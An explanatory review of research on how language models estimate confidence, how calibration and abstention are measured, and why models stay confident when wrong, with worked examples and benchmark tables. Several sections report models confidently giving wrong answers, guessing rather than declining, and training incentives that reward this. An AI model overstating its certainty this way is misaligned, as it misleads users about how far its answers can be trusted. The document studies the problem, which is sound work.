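# Overconfidence of Language Models on Wrong Answers, and Whether They Use More Than Their Confidence Score When They Abstain

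## What is a model's confidence, and when is it too high?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a large body of text, then to follow instructions and answer questions. These models now answer questions on almost any subject, but some of their answers are wrong, and the harm a wrong answer does depends partly on whether it comes with a warning. A model is overconfident when its confidence, however it is measured, exceeds the share of its answers that are right.

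A model can also decline to answer. Ideally it would decline when an error is likely and answer otherwise, which requires a usable estimate of its own reliability. Developers publish little about how good that estimate is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families. These documents gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported whether the model's confidence matched its correctness. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included such a result.

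### Three confidence scores

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, give the formula:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

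Suppose a model can answer a multiple-choice question only with the letters A to D, whose logits are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives A a probability of 81%, B 11%, and C and D 4% each. If the model answers A, its token-probability confidence is 81%.

Most answers are several tokens long. The probability of the whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.71. Both figures measure how likely the model is to write those particular words, not how likely the answer is to be true. A model that can correctly name the capital of France may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris".

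The score also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and computed the token probabilities of each answer in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had produced the answer. Anyone who reports a token-probability confidence therefore has to specify the context in which it was computed.

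Models that reason at length before answering add a further difficulty, because the answer may already be settled by the end of the reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b reasoned through mathematics problems, the probability of its final answer was mostly near 0 or near 1. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the tokens of the final answer can then have artificially high probabilities, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

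A simpler way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives in response, such as "85" on a scale of 0 to 100 or "almost certain". This method works on nearly any task and needs no access to the model's inner workings. That is a large practical advantage because, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) points out, most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities. The paper's experiments also indicate that the internal activity behind stated confidence carries information about how well the answer fits the question, beyond what the token probabilities contain. However, stated confidence is itself generated text, and it changes with the wording of the request.

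The remaining common score is agreement among repeated answers. Researchers ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how often the same answer comes back. If twelve of sixteen answers match, the score is 75%. For free-text answers, they must first decide which ones mean the same thing, and *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses a language model to do this. The method assumes, as the paper states, that variation from run to run reflects the model's uncertainty about the facts. That assumption can be wrong, since a model that has learned a popular misconception might repeat it in all sixteen answers.

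These scores can disagree about the same answers. Matta and colleagues compared three of them on 1,500 factual questions put to a Qwen reasoning model. They measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.825 and stated confidence 0.559. A variant of token-probability confidence, the probability the model gave to "True" when asked to judge its own answer, reached 0.596. But in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models on 17 tasks and found stated confidence somewhat ahead of agreement when each question got only two runs (0.73 against 0.71 in mathematics). A plain average of the two scores reached 0.84, higher than either score alone with eight runs, which suggests that they carry partly different information.

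Researchers treat token-probability and stated confidence as imperfect readings of a model's internal confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct support for this view. Across four models, the two scores correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In one of the models, Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers trained probes on the internal activations just before the answer. Probes are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a property from a model's activations. They recovered much of both scores, and neither score added much information beyond what the activations contained. The paper calls the two scores "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state.

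A model's internal confidence may not be a single coherent probability. For two-step questions, Matta and colleagues compared the model's agreement score on the whole question with its score on the second step alone, after giving it the answer to the first. The second step alone can only be easier, yet its score was lower on 31% of questions. Either the model's internal confidence is incoherent or repeated sampling measures it inaccurately, and the experiment doesn't show which.

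### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy: of the answers given at 70%, 70% are right. Calibration belongs to a set of answers and has no meaning for a single one, which is simply right or wrong. The usual measure of departure from it is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten bands of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

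ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Discrimination is a different property: how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026). Ties count as half (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026), so if every answer has the same score, the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

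The two can differ widely. For example, suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model A gives 60% confidence on every answer, while Model B gives 90% on its right answers and 70% on its wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 60 right answers | 60% | 90% |
| Confidence on the 40 wrong answers | 60% | 70% |
| Average confidence (accuracy is 60%) | 60% | 82% |
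| ECE | 0 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

All of model A's answers fall into one group, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its ECE is 0, but its score is useless for picking out errors. Model B's answers fall into two groups: 60 answers at 90% confidence that are all right, a gap of 0.10, and 40 answers at 70% confidence that are all wrong, a gap of 0.70. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.34, which is very poor. But its AUROC is 1, because the right answer scores higher in each of the 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

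The ECE adds up gaps regardless of their direction, so model B's underconfidence on its right answers and its overconfidence on its wrong ones both increase it. Subtracting accuracy from average confidence gives the net overconfidence, which is 22 percentage points. The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. With only two bands, one below 50% and one above, all of model B's answers would fall in the same band and its ECE would drop to 0.22 without any change in the model.

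Model B's fault is also much easier to fix. Someone who knew the pattern in its scores could make them perfect by relabelling 90% as 100% and 70% as 0%. No relabelling can help model A, because its score carries no information about which answers are right. Methods that rescale confidence scores after the fact typically improve calibration without changing the ranking of answers. One example is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant before the softmax.

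The phrase "overconfidence on wrong answers" can be misleading, because accuracy on wrong answers is zero by definition and any confidence above zero exceeds it. Model A is perfectly calibrated, yet it has 60% confidence on 40 wrong answers. A calibrated model that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence should get about ten of them wrong, and those errors don't indicate a defect. Average confidence on wrong answers becomes informative when compared with confidence on right answers, or with the accuracy of all answers that have the same score. Only measurement can show how overconfident current models are.

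### Abstention, coverage and threshold

Abstention here means declining to answer because the answer may be wrong. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and the threshold is the confidence below which it abstains. With a threshold of 80%, model B would answer 60 questions and decline 40, which would give it a coverage of 60% and prevent every error. Model A has no useful threshold, because a threshold of 60% or lower would allow all 40 errors and a higher one would make the model decline every question.

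Discrimination determines whether a good threshold exists, and calibration helps one find it. Plaut and colleagues note that a calibrated model which answers only above 95% confidence will be wrong at most 5% of the time, so one can set the threshold without trial runs. If the score is miscalibrated, one has to choose the threshold using examples with known answers. Twenty such examples were enough for useful gains in their experiments, though the models they tested are now well out of date. A system can apply a threshold from outside the model by withholding low-scoring answers, or the prompt can give the model one to follow. Researchers can also infer a threshold from a model's behaviour by finding the confidence at which it declines half the time.

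Doubt about the answer is only one reason a model may decline to give one. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer and groups the reasons under the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous, because more than one film has that title. "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" has no answer, because the book does not exist. A request for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door raises a safety concern.

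Many kinds of questions have no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes questions whose answer nobody knows, questions with false premises, and questions that leave out a necessary fact. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Even a model that knew everything about prednisone could be right not to name a dose. This differs from abstaining out of doubt, where the question has an answer but the model may not know it. The two cases are not always easy to distinguish. Itai and colleagues classify the question about the imaginary novel under limits of knowledge, but it could also be called a question with a false premise, because the novel has no author.

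A model may also refuse for safety, declining a request it could fulfil accurately. These replies look similar to refusals for lack of knowledge, and the two kinds of refusal are also partly similar inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of matched prompts and found that both kinds shift a model's activations in largely the same direction, with differences emerging mainly in later layers. Itai and colleagues found a component shared by all three grounds for refusal they studied. A reply of "I can't answer that" is therefore weak evidence of doubt unless the experimenter has ruled out other reasons for refusing.

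Even when every question has an answer and none is harmful, a confidence score does not settle what the model will do. In the study of abstention by Kumaran and colleagues, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which gave a token-probability confidence for each, rescaled to improve its calibration. The researchers then repeated the questions with an extra option to decline. All of them were answerable, although the prompt warned that some might not be. The curve fitted to the model's choices puts the point of even odds at 77% confidence, and it slopes gently:

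P(abstain) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp((confidence − 77) ÷ 20))

At a confidence of 80%, this comes to about 46%. GPT-4o can answer one question and decline another when both have a score of 80%. It was set to pick its most probable option each time, so random sampling hardly explains the difference. Either the score misses part of the model's internal confidence, or something besides confidence affects the decision. Other experiments show a tighter link between confidence and abstention. In one set of tasks, *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that abstention followed the model's answer signal almost exactly as a simple threshold would.

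## How sure are models of the answers they get wrong?

A confidence threshold stops only the errors that score below it. A wrong answer with 95% confidence will get past almost any threshold. Researchers have therefore devised several measures of how confident a model is when it is wrong.

### Measures of confidence on errors

The simplest is the mean confidence on errors, which is the average score of the wrong answers. In the earlier example it is 60% for model A and 70% for model B. An average can hide a few very confident mistakes, however, so some researchers count the errors above a cut-off. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, call their version the unsafe confident error rate:

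UCER = (wrong answers at or above the cut-off) ÷ (all questions)

Their cut-off for high confidence is 80%. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, 15 of them at high confidence. Its UCER is 15%, which is how often a user can expect a confident error. Dividing the 15 by the 20 errors instead gives 75%, which is how often the model's confidence fails to warn the user when an answer is wrong. The UCER falls whenever a model gets more questions right, even if it is just as sure of its remaining errors.

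The Brier score covers right and wrong answers together. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence contributes 0.81, a wrong answer at 50% contributes 0.25, and a right answer at 90% contributes 0.01, so confident errors raise the score heavily. Model A scores 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 and model B scores 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.20. Model B does slightly better despite its much larger calibration error, because better discrimination also lowers the score.

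One further measure needs no confidence score. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a company that compares AI models, takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and asks how many it answered wrongly when it could have declined:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

A model with 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 refusals has a hallucination rate of 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. The rate measures how often the model answers wrongly rather than refusing when it doesn't know the answer, but not how sure it was of its wrong answers.

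### How confident a calibrated model is when it is wrong

A calibrated model's mean confidence on its wrong answers can be sizeable, because even a calibrated model makes some confident errors. We pick out those errors afterwards, using information the model did not have. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers, half at 90% confidence and half at 50%. It would get about 50 of the first half and 250 of the second half wrong, so its mean confidence on wrong answers would be about 57%.

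| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |

The average confidence on the 300 wrong answers is (50 × 90% + 250 × 50%) ÷ 300, or about 57%. On the 700 right answers it is about 76%. The model is not overconfident overall, because its average confidence over all 1,000 answers is 70%, the same as its accuracy.

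For any calibrated model, the expected figure follows from the confidence scores alone. An answer at confidence c has a chance of 1 − c of being wrong, so the errors have an average confidence of

average of c × (1 − c) ÷ average of (1 − c)

In the example this is 0.17 ÷ 0.30, again 57%. A higher figure in the actual data would indicate overconfidence. If only 350 of the 500 answers at 90% were right, there would be 150 errors at 90% and 250 at 50%, and the mean confidence on errors would rise to 65%. But the 65% alone would not show that the model was overconfident, since a calibrated model with different confidence scores could also produce it.

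The direct test is still to compare confidence with accuracy among all answers that have about the same score. In the altered example, answers at 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 20 percentage points. Comparing average confidence with accuracy over a whole test is a cruder check. Both comparisons include answers regardless of whether they are right or wrong.

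A similar problem arises when researchers collect questions that a model got wrong and put them to the same model again. The model will look overconfident on these questions even if its scores are calibrated on questions in general. Overconfidence on a deliberately difficult test may therefore not extend to other questions.

### Overconfidence and the difficulty of the test

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, meaning they committed to an analysis plan in advance. The models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and on multiple-choice questions they gave a number for each option. On average they stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

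That average conceals large differences between tests. Results for two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, illustrate them:

| Test | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: stated confidence | o3: accuracy | o3: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |
| True-or-false trivia | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| Reading comprehension | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |
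| Science questions | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |

GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 61 points across these tests, but its average confidence varied by only 14. It was overconfident by about 50 points on the logic puzzles and underconfident by about 14 on reading comprehension. Psychologists have documented this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard tests and too low on easy ones.

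Difficulty depends on the model as well as the questions. GPT-4o did badly on the logic puzzles and was overconfident, but o3 found the same puzzles easy and was underconfident by 15 points, so not all language models are overconfident on logic puzzles. The comparison covers only 86 puzzles because the researchers kept only questions to which every model gave a usable response.

Tests like these differ in subject and format as well as in difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. LifeEval gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, for example a man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, with wider margins making the question easier.

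The true chance of success comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which list the probability of dying at each age. For a guess g and a margin r, it is

P(success) = sum over ages i from g − r to g + r of P(alive at i) × P(dying at age i, if alive at i)

P(alive at i) is calculated from the age the person has already reached. The formula gives the exact probability that each guess will be correct, so the researchers don't have to estimate accuracy from a limited number of right and wrong answers. It also fixes each question's difficulty before any model answers it, which avoids selection by outcome.

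With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The hard-easy effect therefore appears even when the task stays the same.

Overconfidence varied greatly between models. The researchers fitted a line showing how it increased with question difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as it should as questions get harder, and a slope near 1 means it hardly falls at all. The six models without extended reasoning had an average slope of 0.73, and one of them, Claude Haiku 3, reached 0.996. Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence on average, although its guesses had a 53% chance of being right. The five reasoning models had an average slope of 0.17, and their average confidence was within one percentage point of their true chance of being right.

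Part of that advantage may come from memory. Another language model, acting as judge, found strong evidence of knowledge of the life tables in about 71% of responses from each of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 0.1% of responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a slope of 0.18. The hard-easy effect also persisted when the researchers kept only responses with no sign of such knowledge, so memorization does not explain the whole difference. However, these models are all old now, and a task about lifespans may not represent other subjects.

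The effect is partly statistical. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will change too little as questions get harder, so a model will be overconfident on hard questions even if it has no general bias towards certainty. Training may add such a bias. Either way, a single number can describe a model's overconfidence only on a particular test.

### Confident errors on misleading or incomplete questions

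More recent models can also be confidently wrong. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", written by people aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each text to its writer's age and gender and state their confidence. Lee chose texts that go against expectations. The 17-year-old's was the most formal, while the 45-year-old wrote casually about ice hockey tickets.

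In the table, accuracy and confidence come from the basic version of the task. The correlations combine four versions, which differed in what the prompt told the model about the texts.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
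| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Random matching would give 33% accuracy. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or slightly higher on wrong answers. For the sixth, Claude Fable 5, confidence was only weakly related to correctness. Like model A in the earlier example, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average confidence almost equal to its accuracy, but its scores did not help identify the errors. Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong, so sending only their low-confidence answers for human review would probably have caught fewer errors than sending the same number of answers chosen at random.

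The study's 3,225 scored responses cover only three texts, so a model that misread the formal one could repeat the same error dozens of times. Lee also chose the texts to mislead, and presents the work as a case study that cannot show how common such errors are. The study does show that models released in 2026 can still be severely overconfident, and that models from the same period can differ enormously on the same material.

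DeepSeek V4 appeared less certain, but was no more accurate, when Lee instead asked for a percentage for each of the three possible writers. Its answers had an average entropy of 1.11 bits, where 0 means certainty and 1.58 means that all three writers are equally likely. If it had put an average of 88% on one writer, the average entropy could have been at most about 0.65 bits. Its first choice was right only 18% of the time.

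Tahermazandarani and colleagues studied model errors on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. They first gave five models the ordinary questions, then added increasingly strong warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. The warnings barely changed the models' stated confidence. For example, GPT-4o's average fell from 90.9% to 89.5%. Steady confidence was reasonable here, because the warnings did not remove any information and accuracy stayed about the same, but the paper treats it as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

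Their second experiment is more revealing. The researchers removed the correct option and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place. Every other choice was now wrong. Results for four of the models were:

| Model | Ordinary questions: accuracy | Ordinary questions: stated confidence | Ordinary questions: UCER | Correct option removed: chose "insufficient information" | Correct option removed: UCER |
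|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 3% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 18% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 25% | 37% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 50% | 24% | 76% |

The figures for the fifth model, Llama 3 8B, are inconsistent because its reported share of confident wrong answers in the second experiment is larger than its share of all wrong answers.

GPT-4o's average confidence on the ordinary questions was 91%, so if it had been calibrated, it would have gotten about 9% of them wrong. Its confident errors alone made up twice that share. It made about 83% of its mistakes with at least 80% confidence, compared with about 20% for GPT-5. By this comparison, GPT-4o was clearly overconfident and GPT-5 was not.

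When the correct option was missing, GPT-5 chose a wrong answer more often than GPT-4o but was much less confident in it. Its average stated confidence fell to 69%, and fewer than a quarter of its wrong answers reached the 80% cut-off. GPT-4o declined to answer twice as often, but its confidence was above the cut-off on about 69% of its wrong answers. A model can therefore report doubt in its confidence score and still answer. The setup may have discouraged abstention, because the questions still contained all their clinical information and only the right option was missing. "None of these" would have described the problem more accurately than "insufficient information".

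Measured confidence also depended on the kind of score. In the second experiment, Mistral 7B's stated confidence averaged 99.8% and its token-probability confidence averaged 65.7%, both far above its accuracy of 24%. For GPT-4o, the two averages were close, at 86.3% and 88.3%.

Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and four chatbots to answer trivia questions, predict football results and Academy Award winners, and identify hand-drawn sketches. The people and chatbots estimated their total scores before and after each task. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, written for the university, that both groups expected to do better than they did, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards. Cash gives the example of a person who expects 18 right answers, gets 15 and then guesses 16.

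The most extreme case was a version of Google's Gemini on the sketches. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4. ChatGPT-4 did about as well as the people, identifying 12.5. The models estimated only their total scores, so the results don't show whether they could distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The researchers collected the data over two years, ending no later than 2025, and the models have since been replaced. The result is best taken as a failure of those models to learn from an attempt they had just made.

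### Where the newest models stand

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon were the top three models on a general index of model ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Two benchmarks have relevant results for earlier or closely related models from the same companies.

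Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, developed with the Center for AI Safety, has 2,500 expert-level questions. Models state their confidence with each answer. The benchmark reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, averages the squares, and takes the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than in the ECE. For model B in the earlier example, the root-mean-square error would be 45% and the ECE 34%.

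When the benchmark appeared in 2025, all the models tested had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. Errors that large must reflect overconfidence, because confidence cannot be 80 points below an accuracy of 10%. But the organisers had accepted only questions that several leading models got wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, answered no better than chance. Selecting questions this way exaggerates the overconfidence of those models. It affects later models less directly, although they may share some of their weaknesses.

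The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results as of February 2026. The last column, added here for comparison, gives the approximate calibration error a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46% | 66% |
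| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67% | 76% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79% | 92% |

Calibration errors are much lower than in 2025, partly because models answer more questions correctly. Even a model that is always certain reduces its calibration error as its accuracy rises. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best accuracy, but its calibration error was close to that of a model that never expressed any doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro were about 20 points below that level. Models with similar accuracy can also have very different calibration errors. On Scale AI's August 2025 list, two models with accuracies of 20% and 22% had calibration errors of 34% and 72%.

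Mistakes in the answer key may also inflate these figures. According to the wiki article, an investigation by FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong and appears overconfident. Accuracy has since risen further. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 53% for Claude Opus 5 in July, about the same as for Claude Fable 5.

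The AA-Omniscience test provides more recent evidence about wrong answers, though without confidence scores. It covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and models may decline to answer. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so refusals count as zero. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above 0. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 43, according to Artificial Analysis.

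Version 1.1 of the test, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The two models below reached similar scores in very different ways. Some of the shares are approximations calculated from the published scores.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
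| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partly right or declined | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but usually guessed when it lacked the answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to only about 5% of questions. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called it the least likely to hallucinate, but Gemini 4 Argon had a lower rate, at 4%. A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the September version, at 1%.

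More accurate models have not always been more cautious. Claude Opus 5 answered 7 percentage points more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% between Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The extra right and wrong answers cancelled out, so Fable's net score did not change.

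A model can have a high hallucination rate without being overconfident. Suppose a calibrated model has 80% confidence on 80 questions and 20% on another 20. It answers the first group and declines the second, so it gets 64 right, gets 16 wrong and refuses 20. Its hallucination rate is 16 of the 36 questions it didn't get right, or 44%. Yet it followed the best policy for the net score, which is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. If it answered every question, its rate would be 100% with the same confidence. Claude Fable 5.1's rate could therefore reflect overconfidence, a low threshold for answering, or both. Separating them would require confidence scores for the same questions.

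## Why do models stay confident when they are wrong?

Researchers have proposed at least five causes of overconfidence, and the evidence for them is uneven. Experiments have varied three of them: the method of later training, whether the answer appears to come from the model or from a user, and the use of long reasoning. Two others are exam-style grading, which is supported mainly by a mathematical argument, and learning confident errors from training data, which is supported mainly by examples.

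### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this grading encourages models to guess. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right:

expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

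expected score for declining = 0

When a test counts only correct answers, a model expects a higher score from answering than from declining whenever its chance of being right is above zero. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions with four options. One declines the other 40 and scores 60, while the other guesses and scores about 70, with about 30 errors. Developers who choose training methods by such scores will tend to favour the model that guesses.

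Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses on a scale, and under its rubric, "I don't know" may score below an answer that contains errors. They conclude that adding a few tests of hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

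It proposes that each question should state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should cost t ÷ (1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only when p exceeds t. With a threshold of 90%, an error costs 9 points. Answering at 80% confidence would lose one point on average, and answering at 95% would gain half a point.

The argument explains guessing better than it explains confidence. If a grader checks only the answer, a model that reports 1% confidence in a guess gets the same score as one that reports 99%. Such grading removes the benefit of declining to answer, but it doesn't reward reporting high confidence. Something else must explain why models report so little doubt about their guesses.

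The proof also concerns the best strategy for a test-taker, and the paper does not train models under different grading rules to see what they learn. *Rewarding Doubt* reports better calibration after training with a reward that penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence. This shows that incentives can change confidence, but it does not establish that ordinary grading caused the original overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers and differences in how serious an error is.

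### Training by imitation and by reward

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further in two ways. Imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of example answers. In reward training, or reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training raises the probability of those that score well.

The two methods have different effects on confidence. Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart, and the right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. Let q be the probability it gives to A:

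imitation loss = −0.7 × log(q) − 0.3 × log(1 − q)

expected reward = 0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4 × q

The imitation loss is lowest when q is 70%, which is calibrated because A is right 70% of the time, but the expected reward is highest when q is 100%. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes this argument in general form. The argument also applies to a model's initial training, which is a form of imitation.

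Comparisons of released models fit this account. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, before and after their developers' later training. Later training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but also raised the ECE of token-probability confidence by 13.1 points. Putting the question in a chat format added another 2.7 points. Without the chat format, the ECE rose only from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.384 for Gemma 3 4B. Because later training usually combines several methods, these comparisons cannot show which one was responsible.

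In a more controlled experiment, Xie and colleagues trained copies of one small model, Qwen3 4B, on the same material using imitation, a common form of reward training called GRPO, and DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The table shows averages over seven tests.

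| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reward (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but ECE fell slightly with both, and only DPO reduced AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. The starting model had already gone through reward training, so the experiment shows that imitation can repair an overconfident model, but does not show that reward training made it overconfident.

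The training material also included the model's own answers marked as right or wrong, which gave it direct practice in judging them. GRPO rewarded correct judgements of the same kind, yet the scores stayed mostly near 0 or 1, as expected from the calculation above, which limits their practical use. On trivia questions, Xie and colleagues let the model look up information whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. For the original model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. After imitation, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

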